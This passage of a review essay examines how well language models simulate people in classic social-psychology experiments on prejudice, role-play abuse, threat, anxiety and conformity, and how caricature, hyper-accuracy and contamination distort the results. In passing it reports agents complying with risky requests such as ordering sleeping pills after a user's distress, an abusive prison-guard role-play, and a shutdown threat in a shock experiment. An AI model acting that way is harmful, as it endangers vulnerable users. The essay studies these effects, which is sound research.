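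The agents mostly copied what they had seen their group do, even when that meant favouring the other group. A model that was only reproducing the textbook result of the minimal-group experiment would have kept favouring its own group. GPT-6 Astra appeared unbiased when it played the ten rounds itself, because it split the points evenly from the start and so had no favouritism to copy. Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards the other group but hardly any favouritism towards its own.

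When an agent's group had been generous to its own members, but one insider had been stingy and one outsider generous, the stronger models sided with the outsider, while the four smallest models sided with the group.

Chen's account may also explain Wang and colleagues' results more simply. Their agents increasingly favoured their own group over the rounds, which Wang and colleagues attribute to memories that reinforce the division. An agent with a record of its own earlier choices may just be continuing them, much as the models in the shock experiment may have kept pressing because the conversation already contained many presses. Most of Chen's models did show strong favouritism after seeing only their own past choices, but GPT-6 Astra didn't and copied others instead.

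Conformity can still lead to hostility, because a conforming newcomer will treat outsiders badly if the group's members start doing so. Chen's results for the weaker models also depend on the prompt's wording. When she rewrote the prompt as plain prose, the effect of shared history on GPT-4.1 mini disappeared.

#### Who receives the kindness

Lee ran a longer simulation, with 20 agents and 500 turns, separately for each of six small open models. At each turn, an agent chose one of six acts towards another agent, such as complimenting, cooperating, criticising or gossiping. Each act changed how much the agents trusted each other, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the agents could see group labels, they ended up trusting their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100 depending on the model. The difference was about zero when the labels were hidden.

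The share of negative acts did not rise when the labels were visible, and the bias came from which agents received the friendly ones. Much of the final gap also came from the simulation's rules, because Lee showed the agents their trust scores, so small early differences could reinforce themselves and grow. This discrimination involves no wish to hurt anyone, but it could do real damage, for instance if agents passed work or information mainly to agents from the same company.

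Lee also tested whether scarcity would make the groups more hostile. It does so in people, according to realistic conflict theory, which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif helped develop. Lee allowed each agent only two of the most valuable friendly acts in every ten turns, and the bias fell in all six models. In Qwen3, for example, it fell from 0.100 to 0.062. But in Sherif's theory, groups compete, and one group's gain is the other's loss. Lee's limit applied to each agent separately, and neither group could win anything from the other. The limit also reduced the acts through which the bias had built up. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether real competition would make agents hostile.

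Two other papers replace the arbitrary label with a cue that agents might encounter in practice. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the name of the model family behind each agent, in games where the whole team succeeds or fails together. It includes false names to separate the effect of the label from that of differences in writing style. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) uses the similarity between agents' personas. In both papers, as in Chen's experiments, a finding of no bias may mean that nothing prompted the models to start favouring anyone. Some models also refuse minimal-group tasks, so a finding of bias may apply only to those that took part.

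### Guards and prisoners

In 1971, Philip Zimbardo had college students play guards and prisoners in a mock prison at Stanford University. He ended the Stanford prison experiment early because guards were abusing prisoners, and it became famous as proof that a role can make ordinary people cruel.

Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, adapted it for language models. One copy of a model played a guard and another played a prisoner, and they exchanged 19 messages. The researchers varied four things:

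- the characters' personalities, with an abusive, respectful or unspecified guard and a rebellious, peaceful or unspecified prisoner
- the prisoner's goal, which was either to escape or to get an extra hour in the yard
- whether the prompt said that the conversation was part of research inspired by Zimbardo's experiment
- whether the prompt warned that the conversation might include toxic or abusive language

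The experiment produced 2,000 conversations across five models. The researchers excluded two models because they mixed up the roles so often, for example by writing the prisoner's lines during the guard's turn. Software then scored every message in the remaining 1,200 conversations for toxicity, harassment and violence.

When Campedelli and colleagues had language models play a guard and a prisoner, the guard's personality had the most influence on how abusive the conversations became, while the prisoner's goal made almost no difference. Some conversations also became abusive when the researchers left the personalities blank, and they conclude that assigning the roles is enough to produce abuse.

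"The role alone" still included a lot of direction. Even a guard with no personality was told to maintain order and control in a prison. The prompt also mentioned Zimbardo's experiment in half of all conversations and, in a separate comparison, warned of abusive language in half. Training on prison dramas and accounts of the Stanford experiment would lead a model to associate this setting with cruel guards. The conversations with neither statement are the most informative about the role, but they were still set in a prison. A useful control would give the same model the same power over someone in a setting with no tradition of cruelty, for example as a librarian who decides whether to waive a fine.

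The guard and the prisoner were both characters, so the abuse was role-play. The software that scored the messages might also count a stern order or a threat of solitary confinement as harassment, although a realistic guard might say either. The experiment is a good test of how easily a role can pull a model away from its default character, which matters for companies that deploy models in roles with power over people, but it doesn't show that the default character would abuse anyone.

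Zimbardo's prison experiment is also a poor standard for comparison. He acted as the prison's superintendent and told the guards beforehand to make the prisoners feel powerless, so critics question whether the cruelty came from the role or from his instructions. Campedelli and colleagues call the study controversial and cite the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam, whose own prison study found that guards did not become tyrants just because of their role. Campedelli and colleagues don't claim to replicate human behaviour, and researchers don't agree on what the human finding is.

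### Threats that the researchers write and threats that happen

Psychologists distinguish between realistic threats, which endanger a group's safety or resources, and symbolic threats, which endanger its values or traditions. In real conflicts, the two usually occur together, and researchers can't ethically threaten people with serious harm to study their effects separately.

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, tested physical threats and threats to traditions separately in a simulated town. Its 25 agents had distinct personas, were divided into two arbitrary groups, and went about their lives for three simulated days. The researchers repeatedly added statements to the agents' memories, such as "You strongly feel physically threatened by Group B" or a similar sentence about their traditions. Control agents received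 statements that they did not feel threatened.

Realistic threat raised the rate of hostile acts more than symbolic threat did, and adding symbolic threat to realistic threat made almost no further difference. In the statistical model, the coefficients were 0.33 for realistic threat, 0.16 for symbolic threat and −0.15 for the combination. If the analysis coded each threat as absent (0) or present (1) in the usual way, the rate of hostile acts rose by a factor of

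- e^0.33 = 1.39, or 39%, with realistic threat alone
- e^0.16 = 1.17, or 17%, with symbolic threat alone
- e^(0.33 + 0.16 − 0.15) = 1.40, or 40%, with both

Both kinds of threat also increased the agents' preference for their own group, and friendly contact between the groups was followed by less hostility.

But nothing in the town threatened anybody. The agents were given statements about what they felt, and they then acted like people who felt that way. One character warned another that Group B was taking their homes. This is close to asking a model to write a story about frightened neighbours, and the story will follow what people have written about such neighbours. The researchers also chose a model from the Mistral family because, as they put it, models such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility. That choice makes sense for simulating human conflict, but it means the study can't show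 how those assistants would react to a threat.

Abdurahman and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity directly, as Lin and colleagues did with emotions. Adding a pattern typical of hostile replies raised the hostility of the model's answers from 1.63 to 4.44 on a five-point scale. Adding the patterns for the threat statements raised it only modestly. The link between threat and hostility in the model therefore doesn't depend entirely on instructions in the prompt. But people also associate the two, so a model that has learned to predict human writing would need to represent that link whether or not its own character ever becomes hostile.

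Chen came closer to testing a threat that actually happens. In one condition, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds, and nobody told the agent how it felt. Across the 15 OpenAI models, this had no consistent effect on favouritism towards the agent's own group. Favouritism rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o and fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1. GPT-6 Astra reported feeling much closer to its group, but it treated group members it had never met exactly as before.

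A betrayal by the agent's own group had a stronger effect. When two members targeted the agent and the rest went along with it, most models stopped giving to the group, even to members who had not taken part, and usually kept the points instead of passing them to the other group. When an agent divided points between one of the culprits and a member of the other group, 14 of 15 models gave the culprit about zero. A public reprimand of the culprits by the rest of the group restored agents' identification with the group more than an apology or the return of the points did, but the stronger models still gave the culprits nothing.

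These agents punished the individuals who had wronged them and withdrew from the group that allowed it. This was mild enmity, and it arose from the situation rather than from an instruction to be angry. It may have been mild partly because of the game, in which an agent could refuse to give someone points but could not take points from them or harm them in any other way. An experiment that let agents harm others at some loss to themselves would be a much better test of hostility.

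### Distressing stories and biased answers

Other studies try to put models in an anxious state and measure whether the models become more prejudiced. People tend to show more implicit bias and stereotyping when researchers make them anxious or afraid.

Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, gave 12 models a standard anxiety questionnaire. Six answered consistently when the researchers reworded the questions or changed the order of the answer options. They then placed a short text before each question, either about something that would make the model anxious or about a neutral fact. All six models scored higher for anxiety after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones.

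The bias test used short stories, such as one about a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a cab, followed by the question of who was uncomfortable using the phone. Nothing in the story indicates who, so the correct answer is that there isn't enough information. Any other answer counted as biased.

The effect on bias is less clear than the paper's title suggests. After accounting for the anxiety score, the odds of a biased answer were about 1.9 times as high with an anxious text as with no text, and 2.0 times as high with a neutral one. The neutral texts described ordinary facts and shouldn't make anyone anxious, so much of the increase seems to come from having any unrelated text before the question. Higher anxiety scores were also associated with more biased answers, but not in GPT-4 or Claude-1. The questions had leaked into GPT-4's training data, and Coda-Forno and colleagues suspect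 the same of Claude-1.

The measure also captures guessing as much as prejudice. A model that names the grandson goes against the stereotype, but its answer still counts as biased. An anxious text might just make a model more willing to guess. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to count stereotyped and reversed guesses separately. If anxiety makes a model more prejudiced, only the stereotyped guesses should increase.

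In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 first-person accounts of traumatic events, such as a car accident or an ambush, before each item of an anxiety questionnaire scored from 20 to 80. Its average score was 30.8 without an account, which counts as low anxiety in a person, and 67.8 after one, which counts as high. Accounts of military trauma raised it most, to 77.2. When a relaxation exercise followed the account, the overall average fell to 44.4.

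Ben-Zion and colleagues say they use "anxiety" as a metaphor for the model's answers to the questionnaire. The ambush story and questionnaire items such as "I am tense" are both in the first person, so the model may be continuing the narrator's account when it rates them. Telling the story in the third person, or asking how the narrator feels, would help test this. The study didn't measure bias and relied on Coda-Forno and colleagues for the claim that anxiety increases it.

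In his interview with Calcalist, Ben-Zion said that models in earlier studies became more biased and stereotypical after reading traumatic stories, but he gave no figures. He also described a newer study in which a user first expressed severe distress and later, after an unrelated conversation, asked an AI agent to do something risky, such as ordering 20 packs of sleeping pills. The agent was significantly more likely to comply than without the earlier distress. If that result holds up, emotional conversations can make an agent more dangerous to a vulnerable user because it carries out risky requests, not because it becomes hostile.

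### Reminders of death

Terror management theory holds that people cope with knowing they will die partly by clinging to their culture's beliefs. If so, reminding them of death should make them more hostile to people who challenge those beliefs. Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues reported three early experiments on this in *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II* (1990). In a typical version, participants write about either their own death or something neutral, and later rate both an essay that praises or criticises their country and its author.

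Researchers have had trouble reproducing the effect. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) reported several failures in *A set of failed replications of the mortality salience effects*. *Registered Replication Report Study 3 From Trafimow and Hughes 2012* (Rife, 2025) describes a successful replication by 22 laboratories with 3,447 participants, but it tested only whether reminding people of their mortality makes them think about death, not whether those thoughts make them more prejudiced.

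This manipulation has no sound version for language models. The human effect is too uncertain to serve as a benchmark, and a model has no death like a person's to be reminded of. Asking it to write about a person's death would be role-play. The closest equivalent is a warning that the model will be shut down or replaced, and in Pihlakas and Dagohoy's shock experiment such a threat made almost no difference to how far the models went. But their threat came with an order and a chance to avoid being shut down, whereas the human version reminds people of something nobody can avoid, so the result can't show how a model would respond to that kind of reminder.

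## How do simulated participants differ from real people?

Aher and colleagues simulated four classic studies and failed to reproduce one, a test of the wisdom of crowds. People's guesses about a number are often far off, but their errors tend to cancel out, so the median, or middle guess, is close to the truth. In 1907, Francis Galton reported 787 guesses of the weight of an ox. The median was off by 9 pounds, less than 1%, although the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds.

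Aher and colleagues asked their simulated participants ten general-knowledge questions. In the three newest models, including GPT-4, the median answer to every question was exactly right, and the middle half of the answers were identical. Most simulated participants even gave the correct melting point of aluminium, 660 °C. Galton's crowd was accurate because its varied guesses were combined, whereas the simulated crowd was accurate because nearly all its members gave the right answer.

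Simulated participants can know more or reason better than the people they stand for, a problem called hyper-accuracy. Aher and colleagues suspected that the cause was post-training, which makes models more truthful, because the earlier models did not seem to have the problem. When they asked GPT-4 for a story in which a five-year-old estimates how long a trip to the moon would take, the girl in the story divided 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour and got 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

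### Current models still know too much

Newer models also answer more accurately than the people they are told to imitate. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used reading questions that 2,359 Norwegian pupils had answered. They told each model to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old and added that the student might not always be right. The pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 answered 97.4% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.5%. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any model did. Stronger models also tended to match the pupils less closely than weaker ones from the same developer.

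*KnowledgeGain* (2026), which simulates readers of science news, shows how little a persona helps and how much other correction a model needs.

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.2% | 40.7% | 24.1% |
| Model answering directly | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0% |
| With a mix of personas | 90.2% | 9.8% | 0% |
| Also with a limited memory of the text | 77.6% | 22.4% | 0% |
| Also with the option "I don't know" | 52.9% | 8.5% | 38.6% |
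| With all corrections | 39.1% | 30.5% | 30.4% |

The last row is close to the human one, but a researcher needs the human row to know when to stop correcting.

It is also easier to make a model give more wrong answers than to make it give the wrong answers a real person would give. According to *HACHIMI-II* (2026), a model playing a weak student either solves the problem anyway or makes a mistake at a step the student would have managed. Instead of playing the student, the paper's system predicts a particular learner's next answer in the third person. The resulting spread of scores was 2.4 to 8.4 times closer to that of real students than the best competing method's.

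Hyper-accuracy matters for research on hostility because false beliefs often turn people against others. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon et al., 2025) cites a study in which American partisans overestimated how willing the other party's supporters were to subvert democracy. A simulated partisan who knows the true figures has less reason to fear the other party or retaliate against it. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* points out that an accurate simulation of English opinions about the French must reproduce English people's mistakes about them.

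### Caricature

Giving a model a persona barely changes what it knows, but can have too strong an effect on what it writes about. The result can be a caricature, which reduces a simulated member of a group to exaggerated versions of the traits that set the group apart. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) presents a way to measure caricature. GPT-4 wrote 100 texts for each combination of persona and topic. For comparison, it also wrote about each topic as an unspecified "person", and as each persona with no topic given.

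Cheng and colleagues first tested whether the persona makes a recognisable difference by training a program to tell the persona's texts on the topic from the unspecified person's. If the program does no better than chance (50%), the persona has not changed the answers, so they can't be a caricature.

The second test is exaggeration. The researchers identified the words that distinguish the persona in general from the topic in general, and used them to score how far each set of texts leans towards the persona. They then calculated

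exaggeration = (A − B) / (C − B)

where A is the score of the persona on the topic, B that of the unspecified person on the topic, and C that of the persona with no topic. A result of 0 means that the persona writes about the topic as anyone would, and 1 means that it writes as if nobody had mentioned the topic. With scores of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, exaggeration would be 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75.

On the topic of computers and electronics, GPT-4 discussed computers when simulating an unspecified person but wrote about identity when simulating a nonbinary person. In simulated forum posts, this exaggeration of identity was highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas and lowest for men and women. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones.

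These tests compare the model only with itself, so they can't show how real members of a group write. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares models with 3,200 people across 16 identities. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Four models then answered under the same identities.

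When models answered as White people about what life is like with that identity, their answers were closer to outsiders' imitations than to White people's own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border. The models did not show this tendency in annotation tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

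Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training text. Writers rarely state their own race or disability, so a passage that mentions one may well be by someone outside that group. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the simulated answers closer to those of Black participants.

Caricature also persists in newer models. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared 1,052 American adults with simulations of them, which the current version of the study runs on Claude Opus 5.5. (This is a different team from the one that repeated Many Labs 2 studies with GPT-3.5.) When the prompt contained only demographic details, the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.57 for the simulated people and 0.26 for the real ones. The correlation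 was lower among real people because many of them hold views that don't fit their side.

### Many runs of one model are not many people

Simulated groups can differ too much from one another while the members of each group differ too little. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, had GPT-3.5 play each of 7,530 respondents to American election surveys and rate that person's feelings towards groups such as immigrants, Muslims and the two political parties from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were close to the human ones, but the individual ratings varied less. The researchers also estimated how ratings depended on traits such as age and party. Of these estimates, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those were in the opposite direction.

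Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, does not fix the lack of variety in its answers. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 began writing nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's. Post-training is probably one cause, since *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) links it to a loss of variety in models' concepts. Later models are not necessarily better. Park and colleagues found that answers from Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic prompts had 0.70 times the standard deviation of people's, whereas the older GPT-4o showed little narrowing.

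Too narrow a spread of answers distorts the extremes most. Suppose people's feelings towards a group follow a bell curve on the 0–100 scale, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. A model matches the average exactly, but its standard deviation is only 0.70 times as large, or 14. The table shows how many of 10,000 respondents would give a rating below 10, treated here as intense dislike.

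| | Average | Standard deviation | Distance from 50 to 10 | Ratings below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 20 | 2.0 standard deviations | 228 |
| Model | 50 | 14 | 2.9 standard deviations | 21 |

The model misses about nine in ten of the people who strongly dislike the group. A researcher who checked only the averages would see a perfect match and conclude that almost nobody was hostile enough to cause trouble.

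*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) reports a similar lack of extreme responses. Six models simulated 391 British participants who had read online comments about controversial topics. The models took neutral positions too often, and they shifted their positions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts.

### Digital twins

One proposed remedy is the digital twin, a model that simulates a specific person using a large amount of that person's data. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes twins of more than 2,000 Americans, each given one person's answers to over 500 questions. On questions held back from the twins, their accuracy was 87% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers.

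Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and gave their twins the same questions. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between the twin's and the person's answers, with the gap expressed as a fraction of the scale's range. For example, if the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, they also measured whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers.

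| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Peng and colleagues' digital twins, each a model given 500 of a person's answers, reached an accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.73 for a model given no information about the person and 0.63 for random answers. The 500 answers helped mainly in ranking people relative to one another. The twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no information than to those of the people they simulated, and they varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best results from GPT-4.1.

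The twins were also more trusting than the people they were modeled on, more likely to believe that people are fair, and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. They matched people less well on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable, and seemed to pick that answer more often. People do this in surveys too, a tendency psychologists call social desirability bias, but the twins seem to exaggerate it.

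### Too kind by default, too cruel on request

This tendency towards approved answers could hide hostility, and it may help explain why the models in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* did much worse on socially sensitive topics. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compared group chats written by eight models with human ones and found the simulated chats more polite and more alike. It also found a preference for emotionally positive replies in the kind of datasets that developers use in post-training, where people choose the better of several replies. A model trained on such choices may avoid the insults and grudges that appear in real arguments.

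Researchers can get around this politeness by telling the model to play someone prejudiced, but the model may then exaggerate the prejudice. People rarely describe themselves as prejudiced. Novelists, journalists and opponents use the word about others, so by the reasoning of Wang and colleagues, a model given that label is likely to reproduce an outsider's picture of prejudiced people. Bisbee and colleagues provide some indirect support in their *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), where they describe "exaggerated extremism" in the answers that an early version of their prompt produced. A direct test would compare the answers of a model playing a prejudiced person with those of people who score high on a standard measure of the same prejudice.

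Averaging the two kinds of simulation would not recover the human rate. Suppose a fifth of employers are prejudiced against some group, and a researcher wants to know how often employers in a hurry reject a qualified applicant from that group.

| | Share of employers | Real rejection rate | Simulated rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the prejudice | 20% | 50% | 95% |
| Do not hold it | 80% | 25% | 2% |
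| All employers | 100% | 30% | 21% |

The simulated total is close to the real one, but the rejections come from different employers. Two-thirds of the real rejections (20 of 30 percentage points) come from employers without the prejudice who are careless or suspicious because they are hurried, while more than 90% of the simulated ones come from prejudiced employers. A researcher relying on the simulation would conclude that discrimination comes from bad character and overlook the effect of the situation, which the experiment was meant to study. The models made the same mistake in their stories about Milgram's teachers, where they tied cruelty to the teacher's personality.

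### Can better simulations fix this?

Defenders of the method argue that most of these faults come from thin prompts and from models trained to be assistants. One response is to describe the person in more depth, which Kang, Moon and colleagues tested on hostility between American parties. They argue that short demographic prompts make a model answer as outsiders imagine a Democrat or Republican would. They instead had base models, which have not been trained as assistants, generate life stories by answering open-ended interview questions, while a second model rejected answers that contradicted the story so far. They used the resulting backstories, which averaged 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words), as personas.

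One study gave simulated personas long backstories and compared their answers with people's on questions where insiders and outsiders are known to disagree. In the human survey, for example, Democrats rated their own party's morality and intelligence far higher than Republicans did. With the long backstories, the spread of the personas' answers was up to 87% closer to the human one than with earlier methods. This is encouraging because caricature should do the most harm in studies of hostility. However, 87% is the best case, and the questions were about opinions of the other side, not about harming it.

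Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 participants about their lives for about two hours, and the participants also completed surveys. With both the interviews and the surveys, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted 72.8% of answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, compared with 60.4% from demographic details alone. When participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The spread of the model's answers rose from 0.70 to 0.87 of the human spread. In the 0–100 scale example, that would raise the number of intense dislikers the model finds from 21 to about 108, still less than half of the real 228. The correlation between attitudes and ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, about 60% of the way to the human figure.

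Each simulation also agreed more with the person it was modeled on than with a generic simulation, the reverse of what Peng and colleagues found. The difference may come from the newer model, the interviews or the questions. Peng and colleagues used new studies on many topics, while the interviews covered many of the same topics as the General Social Survey.

The extra detail did not improve predictions in five economic games played for real money, in which people made decisions such as how much to share or whether to cooperate. Simulated players stayed too close to the choice that earns the most, and predicting the sample's average choice for everyone would have been about as accurate. These games are the part of the study most like experiments on unfairness and retaliation, so better predictions of attitudes may not mean better predictions of hostile acts.

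Researchers have also fine-tuned models on human data to bring them closer to people. Park and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5 27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. It predicted 75.2% of the survey answers and closed a median of 69% of the gap to people across eight kinds of distortion, compared with 54% for the prompted model. But in the games it gave nearly everyone the same answer, and it now erred towards generosity instead of self-interest. Peng and colleagues found that twins built on Centaur, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to predict human behaviour, did worse than twins built on GPT. Like calibration, fine-tuning needs human answers, which are scarcest for the most harmful situations.

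The most radical reply is to stop using assistants as simulated people. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe a base model as a mixture of speakers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

A language model in effect picks a speaker who fits the conversation so far, with a certain personality, mood, beliefs and goals, and then writes what that speaker would say next. If the conversation reveals little about the speaker, many speakers fit and the replies vary widely. Post-training fixes the speaker's personality as the assistant's, whatever the conversation suggests. On this account, lost variety and excessive agreeableness are faults of post-training and not of language models in general.

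Their experiments support this for everyday dialogue. They compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own, as one would expect if both came from the same distribution. The post-trained models predicted their own replies very well and human replies much less well.

Base models sometimes wander off the subject, however, and can lose track of what the speaker wants in a long conversation. The researchers therefore had a base model write several candidate replies and a post-trained model choose one without rewriting any. This combination gave the best overall results. In research on hostility, though, the post-trained model could bring the old problem back by rejecting realistic insults as poor fits.

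## Is the model responding to the situation or recognising the experiment?

Most of the experiments that researchers run on language models are famous, so the models' training text probably includes descriptions of them and their results. Researchers call this contamination.

Contamination makes a successful replication hard to interpret. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors in about a third of cases. If a model does the same, the group's answers may be swaying it much as they swayed people, or it may be reproducing the published result from its training data. It may also have recognised a conformity experiment and be acting the part of a subject, much as people change their behaviour when they know a researcher is watching.

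To tell these apart, a researcher can disguise the experiment, replace its content with something invented, or do both.

| Would the effect appear? | Textbook content, experiment not named | Invented content, not named | Textbook content, named | Invented content, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recall | Yes, if the wording is familiar | No | Yes | No |
| Acting the part | Only if the model recognises the experiment unaided | Only if the model recognises the experiment unaided | Yes | Yes |

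Aher and colleagues' story about submerging a driver replaced only the content, which can't separate susceptibility from acting the part.

### One task, with and without its name

Joy Bose, an independent researcher, made all four comparisons in a set of experiments called PsyAgentBench. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* reports 41,904 trials. In the named condition, the prompt told the model which study it was in, such as a replication of the Asch experiment. In the blind condition, the prompt presented the same task as routine work. The invented version of each task kept the original structure but used different material, such as strings of symbols to match instead of lines. Bose also ran each combination without a persona, with an agreeable one and with a disagreeable one.

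The table shows results from four of the experiments for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, run without a persona. In each row, 0 means the manipulation had no effect.

| Experiment | People | Blind, textbook | Blind, invented | Named, textbook | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
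| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the blind conformity test, the model never followed the group. Each cell had 120 trials, and a model with a 3% conformity rate would produce that result only about 2.6% of the time (0.97¹²⁰). When the prompt named the experiment, the model conformed in 83.3% of trials, more than twice the human rate. In some of these replies, it gave the correct answer and then wrote that it was following the group anyway. That looks like role-playing, but Asch's participants also went along with plainly wrong answers, so these replies alone don't show that it was.

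The drop from 83.3% to 39.2% on invented content suggests that recall also played some role. It played a larger one in Llama 3.3 70B, which hardly ever conformed without a persona. With the agreeable persona and the experiment named, Llama conformed in 46.2% of trials with lines but only 3.8% with symbols, while gpt-oss-120B conformed in 96.7% and 85.8%. This comparison is imperfect because the Llama models misread the symbols in up to 10% of cases even when answering alone. The agreeable persona also described someone who "values group harmony highly", which is close to an instruction to agree with the group.

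The name of an experiment may also work as an instruction. A model told that it is in a conformity study might conform because the word suggests it, without recognising Asch's procedure. Bose proposes a control in which the prompt gives the wrong name, for example by telling a model in the line task that it is in an anchoring study. If conformity disappeared, the name would be causing the behaviour, and if it remained, the model would probably be recognising the task. Nobody has run this control in PsyAgentBench yet.

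Framing is the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or as losses. In the classic version, people choose between a sure result and a gamble during a disease outbreak. Most prefer the sure option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and far fewer do when they are described as deaths. In the blind condition, gpt-oss-120B nearly always took the sure option under both wordings. With the experiment named, it took the sure option 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses, an effect of 0.62. The effect grew to 0.79 when the story was about an invented logistics failure, whereas it should have shrunk if the model were repeating a remembered statistic. The model could still have learned the general pattern, that subjects in a framing study avoid risk for gains and seek it for losses, and applied it wherever the experiment was named.

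Anchoring fits none of the three explanations well. People's estimates drift towards a number they have just seen (the anchor), even an arbitrary one. The usual index is the difference between the average estimates of people shown a high anchor and people shown a low one, divided by the difference between the two anchors. If the anchors are 200 and 1,000 and the average estimates are 400 and 800, the index is (800 − 400)/(1,000 − 200), or 0.5. On general-knowledge questions, gpt-oss-120B gave the answer it knew, another case of hyper-accuracy. On invented quantities, it returned roughly the number in the prompt. Since that number was the only information available, using it may have been sensible rather than a sign of extreme susceptibility. The model did not show the human pattern of knowing something about the answer and still being pulled towards the anchor.

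People are more likely to continue a failing project if they have already put money into it. The model never showed this sunk cost effect, whether or not the prompt named it, used invented content or gave the model a persona. Bose told the model that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective, and the model chose to abandon it every time or nearly so. The result also limits how much of the model's behaviour we can explain as acting out effects it recognises, because sunk cost is about as well known as framing, yet naming it did not produce the effect.

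### When refusals change the sample

In Bose's fifth experiment, gpt-oss-120B often refused to do the minimal-group task. When the prompt named the study and used the textbook groups (people who prefer the painter Klee and people who prefer Kandinsky), the model refused in 23.8% of trials without a persona, 2.5% with the agreeable persona and 1.9% with the disagreeable one.

Naming the study raised the refusal rate from 14.4% to 23.8% for the painting groups, but lowered it from 19.4% to 10.0% for invented groups formed by a coin toss. Perhaps the study's name made it clearer that the invented groups were harmless, while real painters' names made the task look more like actual discrimination.

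Refusals matter because they can remove more trials from one condition than from another. Suppose that, in both conditions, the model would give everything to its own group in 25 of 100 runs and split the points evenly in the other 75, so the true average favouritism is 0.25. With a persona, the model refuses in two runs, and the measured average stays close to 0.25. Without one, it refuses in 24. If it would have favoured its own group in all 24, the measured average is 1/76, or 0.01. If it would have split the points evenly in all 24, the average is 25/76, or 0.33. The same behaviour can therefore look almost unbiased or more biased than it is, depending on which runs are lost, and the researcher can't tell which from the remaining data.

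When Bose named the study and the model did answer, it modestly favoured its own group. With the painting groups, its favouritism was 0.22 to 0.25 without a persona or with the agreeable one, compared with about 0.35 for people. Bose treats the refusals as the more trustworthy finding. The program at first filed them as unreadable replies because it looked for phrases with straight apostrophes, and the model wrote curly ones.

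Refusals were most common without a persona, the condition closest to direct participation. A study of the model's own behaviour may therefore lose more data to refusals than a role-play study, and lose it on the sensitive topics that matter most for research on hostility.

Two other experiments failed for reasons that apply well beyond PsyAgentBench. One tested reciprocity, people's tendency to agree to a burdensome request from someone who has just done them a favour. With or without the favour, the agreeable persona always agreed and the disagreeable one almost never did, so the experiment measured only the persona. Without a persona, the favour raised agreement in one condition and lowered it in another.

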